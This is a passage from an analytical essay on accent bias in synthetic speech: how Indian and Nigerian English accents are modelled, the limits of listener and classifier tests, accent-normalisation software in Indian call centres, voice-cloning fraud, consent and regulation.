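The assumption is weakest where people learn English from others who already share the accent. Many Indians start learning English at about six from Indian teachers and use it mostly with other Indians. Wiltshire and Harnsberger (2006), in *The influence of Gujarati and Tamil L1s on Indian English*, asked whether such speakers follow a common Indian model or carry over the sounds of their first languages. They recorded five Gujarati and five Tamil speakers, all proficient in English.

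Tamil generally doesn't use the difference between p and b to distinguish words, but the Tamil speakers consistently kept the two apart in English. Gujarati has no separate short vowel like the one in "ship", but the Gujarati speakers distinguished it from the vowel in "sheep". They must have learned these contrasts from the English around them. However, the Gujarati speakers pronounced the vowels of "pull" and "pool" almost alike, and the two groups differed in intonation. Rises made up 56% of the pitch movements on prominent words for Gujarati speakers and 37% for Tamil speakers.

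The sound at the start of "pin" is harder still to predict from a first language. Americans and Britons release a puff of air after this p. Gujarati has a p with a puff and one without, so a system that picked the nearest Gujarati sound would presumably choose the one with the puff, but the Gujarati speakers mostly used the one without. Wiltshire and Harnsberger discuss spelling as one possible explanation. When Indians write Gujarati in the Roman alphabet, they use "ph" for the p with a puff and "p" for the one without, so a reader who sees "pin" leaves out the puff. A model trained on recordings of Gujarati could not learn this habit.

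The study had only ten speakers, but later work also suggests that Indian English is partly shared among speakers and partly tied to their first languages. Sirsa and Redford (2013), in *The effects of native language on Indian English sounds and timing patterns*, asked listeners whether Indian English sentences came from speakers with the same first language or different ones. The speakers' first languages were Hindi and Telugu, and only listeners familiar with Indian English could tell the two groups apart. Accent Vector's Hindi accent comes from people speaking Hindi in two northern states, so it might convince an American but still sound wrong for a native Telugu speaker from Hyderabad.

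Mixing the British and Hindi vectors, each at half strength, lowered the classifier's probability of a South Asian accent to 7%, from 24% with the Hindi vector alone, even though Indian English developed from British English in contact with Indian languages. The lower strength explains some of the drop, and the classifier tends to favour British accents in mixtures. Nor could any mixture of the two supply conventions that speakers developed in India.

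Some Nigerians have no first language other than English whose sounds could be applied to their English. Aboh (2023), in *Attitudes towards Nigerian Englishes*, surveyed 406 students who had lived in Nigeria all their lives, and 30.5% gave English as their first language. These students presumably still have Nigerian accents, learned from other Nigerians.

Aboh played the students recordings of two Hausa, two Igbo and two Yoruba speakers and asked where each came from. The students found it hard to tell Igbo speakers from Yoruba speakers, which Aboh suggests may reflect a change in progress in southern Nigeria. Only the Hausa speakers pronounced an f as p, as in "apraid" for "afraid". All six speakers used an "aw"-like vowel where most other accents have the vowel of "cup". That could be a Nigerian norm, or speakers of each language might have adopted the same replacement separately because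 all three languages lack the English vowel. A system trained on Yoruba speech might capture the features that identify a Yoruba speaker, but the recordings would provide no direct evidence of which features Nigerians share.

### A community's accent or an outsider's impression

Two features of the rules for Indian English look more like an outsider's impression than a description. One is that they replace every v with w, so "very" becomes "wery". Most of Wiltshire and Harnsberger's speakers usually used a single sound for both letters, made with the lower lip near the upper teeth and falling somewhere between an English v and w. An American may well hear that sound as a w in "very".

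The rules also start from American pronunciation and never remove the r from words like "car". The ten Indian speakers pronounced such r's only about 16% of the time. An earlier survey that Wiltshire and Harnsberger cite found 12% among Indians educated in English and 62% among those educated in an Indian language. So although the method is meant to reduce American bias, its edited phonemes keep an American feature that many educated Indian speakers lack. The Hindi voice may soften it.

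Lertpetchpun and colleagues say that a standard version of an accent is an idealisation, and that their rules deliberately cover only a few prominent features. But the usual tests give high scores for those same features. In one experiment, a single rule, pronouncing t, d and r with the tongue tip curled back, raised the classifier's probability of a South Asian accent from 71% to 95%, while all five rules together raised it to 92%. A developer guided by that score would have no reason to reproduce the accent's other features.

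Asking listeners to pick an accent from a list has a similar effect, because an exaggerated accent is easier to identify than a subtle one. The listeners who judged Accent Vector and the phonological rules lived in the United States, and few if any had grown up with the accents they heard. The listeners who judged MacST's Korean accent knew that accent well. They also rated real Korean speakers, and comparing the ratings showed that MacST's accent was exaggerated.

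The same comparison would be easy to add for the other methods. A few recordings can also correct the rules. Ten people were enough to show that the r in "car" is usually silent in Indian English, which could not have been learned from recordings of Hindi because it concerns how Indians pronounce English.

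## What accent bias does to speakers and listeners

Researchers have much less evidence about who is worse off when a synthetic voice loses an accent than about the loss itself. In *Not My Voice!* (2024), Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang collected 35 reported incidents of harm or potential harm from synthetic speech between 2019 and 2023. They sorted the harms by whether the people affected were the subject of a synthetic voice, interacted with it, suffered because of it without ever hearing it, or were excluded from it.

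Accent bias mostly belongs under Hutiri and colleagues' category of exclusion, which covers stereotyping, erasure (leaving a group out) and homogenisation (representing people without what makes them distinct). A voice menu with no Nigerian English would be erasure, and a voice clone that gives a Glaswegian a generic Scottish accent would be homogenisation. None of the 35 incidents involved exclusion, but the researchers kept the category because they expect cases to appear as more products use synthetic speech.

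The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that exclusion is rare, because the researchers relied mainly on public incident databases, and people are far more likely to report a fraud than a voice missing from a menu.

### Effort and trust

Researchers have measured the extra effort of understanding an unfamiliar accent, though mostly with human speakers. In *Disentangling segmental and prosodic factors to non-native speech comprehensibility* (2024), native English speakers heard pairs of recordings, one by a native (L1) speaker and one by a non-native (L2) speaker, and chose the one that took less effort to understand. They found the L2 speakers harder to follow. If familiarity is the reason, a Nigerian who rarely hears American English would find a screen reader with an American accent harder to follow than one with a Nigerian accent, but this experiment didn't test that.

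In *Accentism for profit?*, Babel and Cardoso (2026), linguists at the University of British Columbia, argue that familiarity is what makes an accent easy to understand. They point out that people find accents easier to understand as they hear more of them. An American voice would then pose little difficulty for someone who grew up with American films, and would become easier with use for everyone else.

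Accent also affects how much people trust a voice, and Babel and Cardoso write that this applies to voice assistants as well as people. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found no detectable effect of accent when viewers watched videos of speakers with standard American or other accents, but the accents differed only slightly. A separate group rated the standard accents 27 on average and the others 18, on a scale where 100 meant standard American. Errors in the subtitles, however, lowered viewers' opinions of the speaker and the content. Speakers whom speech recognisers transcribe badly could therefore lose credibility even with viewers who don't mind their accent.

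### Depending on a voice that sounds like someone else

A person who can no longer speak may use a synthetic voice in every conversation, so a wrong accent could matter more to them than to anyone else. The evidence for this harm is indirect. People can usually tell a clone of their own voice from a recording, but that doesn't show that the difference distresses them. People also vary in how much they care about their accent, and some of Michel and colleagues' interviewees attached little emotional importance to theirs.

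A patient might prefer a weaker accent in some situations. Yang and colleagues interpret their Mandarin results as a possible trade-off between identity and intelligibility. Someone might want the clearer voice for a call to a bank and the more faithful one at home, but a system that always flattens the accent doesn't offer that choice.

### Stereotypes and the spread of one accent

Researchers have measured exaggeration in synthetic accents. In one experiment, listeners rated a synthetic voice's Korean accent about twice as strong as the accents of real Korean speakers. The experiment did not test whether such voices reinforce stereotypes, which would require measuring whether hearing the voice changes what people think of Koreans.

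The claim that synthetic voices will spread one accent as the norm has also been only partly tested. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) starts from the fact that people in conversation tend to become more alike in vocabulary, speed and pitch. Experiments have found that people also adapt this way to machines, including robots and virtual tutors. Between people, repeated adaptation can lead to lasting changes in how individuals, and eventually communities, speak. Assistants that talk to very large numbers of people in similar accents might have the same effect.

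Most experiments with machines end with the conversation, so they can't show whether anyone still speaks differently a week later. The closest precedent that Székely and colleagues cite is a television study, in which researchers in Glasgow linked viewers' use of two features of London speech, including "think" pronounced as "fink", to their psychological engagement with characters in the London soap opera *EastEnders*. This makes it plausible that hearing a voice through a loudspeaker can change an accent, although people who already spoke that way may have been more drawn to the programme. Székely and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with an assistant because it replies to its users, but they acknowledge that some people may resist it.

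### How accent normalisation works

Some companies deliberately remove accents using accent normalisation, which converts a person's speech to a mainstream accent while keeping the words and, as far as possible, the voice.

*PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on Indian English, that changes a speaker's accent to American fast enough for live conversation. An encoder turns the incoming speech into 50 tokens per second, each one of 200 possible types. A second network replaces these with the tokens it predicts for an American pronunciation, and it can use only 40 milliseconds of upcoming speech to do so. A decoder then produces audio from the new tokens and an embedding of the speaker's voice. The total delay is at most 241 milliseconds.

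Training this network requires pairs of recordings in which the same person says the same thing in both accents, and few people can provide them. The researchers therefore made artificial pairs from about 250 hours of Indian English speech. They used F5-TTS to generate American-accented speech from the transcripts, matched its timing and pauses to each original speaker's, and converted it to that speaker's voice.

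The table shows the results for four Indian speakers who were not in the training data. Listeners rated how foreign the accent sounded on a nine-point scale and rated sound quality from 1 to 5.

| Speech | Foreign accent | Quality | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian speakers, original | 5.00 | 3.83 | 11% |
| Indian speakers, rebuilt without conversion | 4.89 | 3.49 | 35% |
| Indian speakers, converted | 4.14 | 3.49 | 24% |
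| American speakers, original | 3.90 | 3.92 | 5% |

Accent conversion closed about three quarters of the gap in perceived accent, but it more than doubled the speech recogniser's error rate. The encoder and decoder caused the extra errors, since speech that they rebuilt without any conversion had an even higher error rate. If people mishear the speech in the same way, an American customer would understand the agent better with the software switched off.

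*TokAN* shows that normalisation can make speech clearer when the software can look further ahead. Error rates fell, as described earlier, and listeners' ratings of accent strength dropped from 47 to 22 out of 100, while naturalness rose from 60 to 71. When the output had to last as long as the original, naturalness reached only 63, probably because the software had to stretch some syllables to fill the time.

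The speaker's identity suffered, however. Listeners chose the versions that sounded most and least like the original speaker, and the researchers calculated:

similarity = (times chosen as most similar − times chosen as least similar) / times heard

Listeners who rated *TokAN*'s output thought speakers sounded less like themselves after accent conversion, although vendors often say that conversion leaves a person's identity intact. Speech that was rebuilt without changing the accent scored 0.42, and converted speech scored −0.08.

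### The dispute in call centres

Teleperformance, an outsourcing company based in Paris, introduced accent-altering software at an office near New Delhi in 2023. The Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025) reports that the software now alters the speech of at least 42,000 Indian agents. One of them, Kartikeya Kumar, had tried to lose his accent by imitating dialogue from Marvel films, and for three years he hesitated before picking up the phone. He described the software as a relief and said, "If it makes the caller happy, it makes me happy, too."

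The software comes from Sanas, a Californian company. In Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, Sanas co-founder Shawn Zhang says the company was inspired by a friend whose performance ratings and pay fell because customers complained about his accent. Zhang says clients report shorter calls, fewer hang-ups and more satisfied customers. Sanas has an obvious interest in these results, but having to repeat themselves less often would benefit agents as well as their employers.

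Babel and Cardoso reply that the perceived strength of an accent is a poor guide to how well people understand it. This objection is only partly convincing, because some changes in pronunciation do make speech easier to follow, as *TokAN*'s results suggest. They also ask why, if the aim is comprehension, there is no sign of companies altering Québécois or Newfoundland accents. That question is harder to answer. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, told Canadian HR Reporter that listeners regard some accents, such as European ones, as more prestigious than others. She added that people often blame an agent's accent for problems caused by a bad line.

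Normalisation may also fail to stop abuse. Babel and Cardoso write that call centre agents have seen customers become abusive when the words and grammar don't match the accent, making it seem fake. Normalisation software is prone to this mismatch because it changes only the accent. A customer would hear an agent say "Please do the needful", a common phrase in Indian English, in an American accent. The pronunciation can also be slightly wrong. In an article on downes.ca, a journalist who heard a demonstration of Sanas was impressed, but after a few sentences noticed the stress on the wrong syllable of "technology".

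Supporters also argue that agents should be free to choose. Periatt, writing for Sanas, describes an on/off switch "entirely in the agent's control". But Zhang acknowledges that some clients prefer to deploy the software for everyone. Even with a switch, an agent whose pay depends on short calls and good ratings isn't entirely free to turn it off. Agents also don't hear the converted voice, so they can't easily judge what they are agreeing to.

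In *Controllable Accent Normalization via Discrete Diffusion*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2026) let the user set how much of a speaker's accent to keep. Their system estimates which of the speaker's tokens a native speaker would also have produced. It can reuse only the tokens most likely to match and generate the rest, or reuse more of them to keep more of the accent. An employer could control this setting as easily as an agent could.

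The objection about conformity applies even when every agent freely chooses to use the software. Ramjattan (2024) argues in *Accent modification and workplace accentism* that changing workers' accents reproduces the belief that some accents are inherently better than others. Zhou Koval thinks the software might shield agents from rudeness but would not reduce the underlying bias, because people need to hear different accents to regard them as normal. Each agent who uses it may be better off, while customers hear fewer Indian accents and become less tolerant of the agents who don't use it.

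Companies pressured agents to change their accents long before this software existed. The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate notes that workers in India and the Philippines often went through accent training and adopted American names. Software may be less of a burden for these workers than imitating an American all day, which is a good reason for them to want it but doesn't justify requiring them to sound American.

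The evidence from workers is too limited to show what most of them think. Kumar welcomed the software, and so did an agent whom Sanas quotes in its marketing. Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* quotes a press report in which Akhilesh Agarwal, who spent two unhappy years in a Bangalore call centre, objected to the software. Zhang says surveys usually show that agents become more satisfied after they start using Sanas, including some who were sceptical. But agents may hesitate to criticise a tool their employer has chosen, and any who left because of it wouldn't be in the surveys.

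Canadian telecommunications unions told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that using AI to mask the accents of overseas agents could "mislead Canadians" about where the jobs are (Lévesque, 2026). The unions want companies to tell customers when they are using AI. Telus, the Canadian company at the centre of the dispute, says it doesn't currently use the software on calls with its own subscribers in Canada and will make its disclosures clearer. Telling customers would deal with the deception, but it might also bring back some of the hostility that the software is supposed to prevent.

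The case for normalisation is strongest when speakers use it for their own purposes. Quamer and colleagues designed PHONOS for privacy, because an accent can reveal where an anonymous speaker comes from even when the timbre of the voice has been changed. If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees have a Scottish accent, an anonymous caller with that accent is one of 50 possible people instead of 5,000.

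### Impersonation and detection

Better accented synthesis would also make it easier to impersonate people whom current systems imitate badly. Hutiri and colleagues collected incidents that include frauds in which grandparents heard what seemed to be a grandchild in trouble. A clone of a Scottish grandson that sounds partly American might make his grandmother suspicious. Yang and colleagues found that listeners were less convinced by clones of accented speakers, which suggests that these speakers may have some accidental protection. However, the listeners were strangers judging pairs of clips, and a frightened relative on a poor phone line may not notice a wrong vowel.

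Criminals may soon be able to add the accent separately. *AccentCanvas* (2026) describes a single model that can remove an L2 accent or give one to an L1 speaker. When adding an accent, it matched the requested one better than the systems it was compared with. However, a speech recogniser got 17.1% of the words wrong in its output, against 5.8% for *TokAN*. Part of that difference could come from the recogniser's trouble with L2 accents.

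Deliberately keeping accented synthesis poor would be a bad defence against voice-cloning fraud. It would deny patients and other users a voice that sounds like them, and it would protect them only until somebody built a better model. Mainstream accents can already be cloned convincingly, and people who have them need the same safeguards, such as calling a relative back on a known number.

Automatic checks could also treat accents unequally. Quamer and colleagues cite research showing that speaker verification software, which some banks use to confirm a caller's identity, is strongly biased by accent. Using ECAPA-TDNN to measure the distance between recordings, Yang and colleagues found that clones of standard Mandarin speakers were on average 0.416 from the originals, while genuine recordings of the same accented speaker were on average 0.417 from each other. A bank that rejected any caller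 more than 0.416 from the stored recording would catch about half the clones of standard speakers, but it would also reject about half the genuine accented callers.

The study's conversational recordings of accented speakers probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers also compared three-second clips, and a real bank would use longer ones. Setting a separate limit for each customer would help, but the bank would need several recordings of each person.

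If nearly all the genuine speech in a synthetic-speech detector's training data is American, the detector may treat an unfamiliar accent as a flaw in synthesis and flag real people as fake. If most of the synthetic clips have flattened accents, it may instead learn that a strong accent is a sign of a real person, and miss fakes made with a better accent model. These are predictions based on how such detectors learn, and testing them would require error rates for real and synthetic speech in each accent.

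### Consent and community control

In five of the incidents Hutiri and colleagues collected, companies built synthetic voices from voice actors' recordings. Some of the actors had signed contracts as early as 2005, long before anyone could have explained what current software would do with the recordings. The researchers call this identity hijacking. It differs from impersonation because the company wants an attribute of the voice, such as a North American accent, and doesn't care who the actor is. The same is true of any developer looking for "a Scottish voice", as in Gayanne Potter's dispute over ScotRail's announcer.

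Meaningful consent would have to specify the uses, the buyers and what happens when the technology changes. Consent is also hard to withdraw in practice. A developer can delete a recording, but a model already trained on it keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains it.

An accent also belongs to more people than those who record it. A few dozen speakers could consent to a dataset that lets any company sell their community's accent, or any fraudster imitate it, and the rest of the community would have no say. Hutiri and colleagues count a group's loss of its ways of speaking as a form of cultural dispossession. A community might reasonably want its accent in screen readers but not in advertisements or automated sales calls.

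Giving communities control means somebody has to decide who speaks for everyone with a Yoruba accent, and a committee that refused all uses would also deny the voice to a patient who needs it. As a compromise, a local organisation could hold the recordings and license them for particular purposes, with individual speakers still able to refuse. That would slow research, since open datasets are useful largely because anyone can download them.

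### Regulation

The regulatory proposals in the Canadian dispute concern disclosure, jobs and data, not how well a voice reproduces an accent. A company could comply with everything the unions propose and still sell an "Indian" voice that Indian listeners don't recognise. Unifor's *CTWA calls for federal leadership on use of AI* proposes a national framework to protect workers' and customers' rights, and a permanent working group of employers, unions and civil society. In May 2026 the responsible minister said Canada's promised AI strategy would consider the effects on employment.

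In their account, the unions cite no law, technical standard or procurement rule on accent performance. That is weak evidence that none exists, especially outside Canada. The lawyer's comment in the Potter case, that UK law doesn't protect a voice as such, concerns ownership of a voice, not the quality of its accent.

Public purchasers could set requirements without a new law. IBTimes UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise' Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication* lists the NHS and parts of the British government among Teleperformance's clients, though this doesn't mean the software alters their calls. A hospital buying synthetic voices for patients could ask the supplier for accent ratings by listeners from each patient's region, alongside ratings of recordings of real speakers. A call-centre contract could require that agents be allowed to refuse accent normalisation without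 any effect on their pay.
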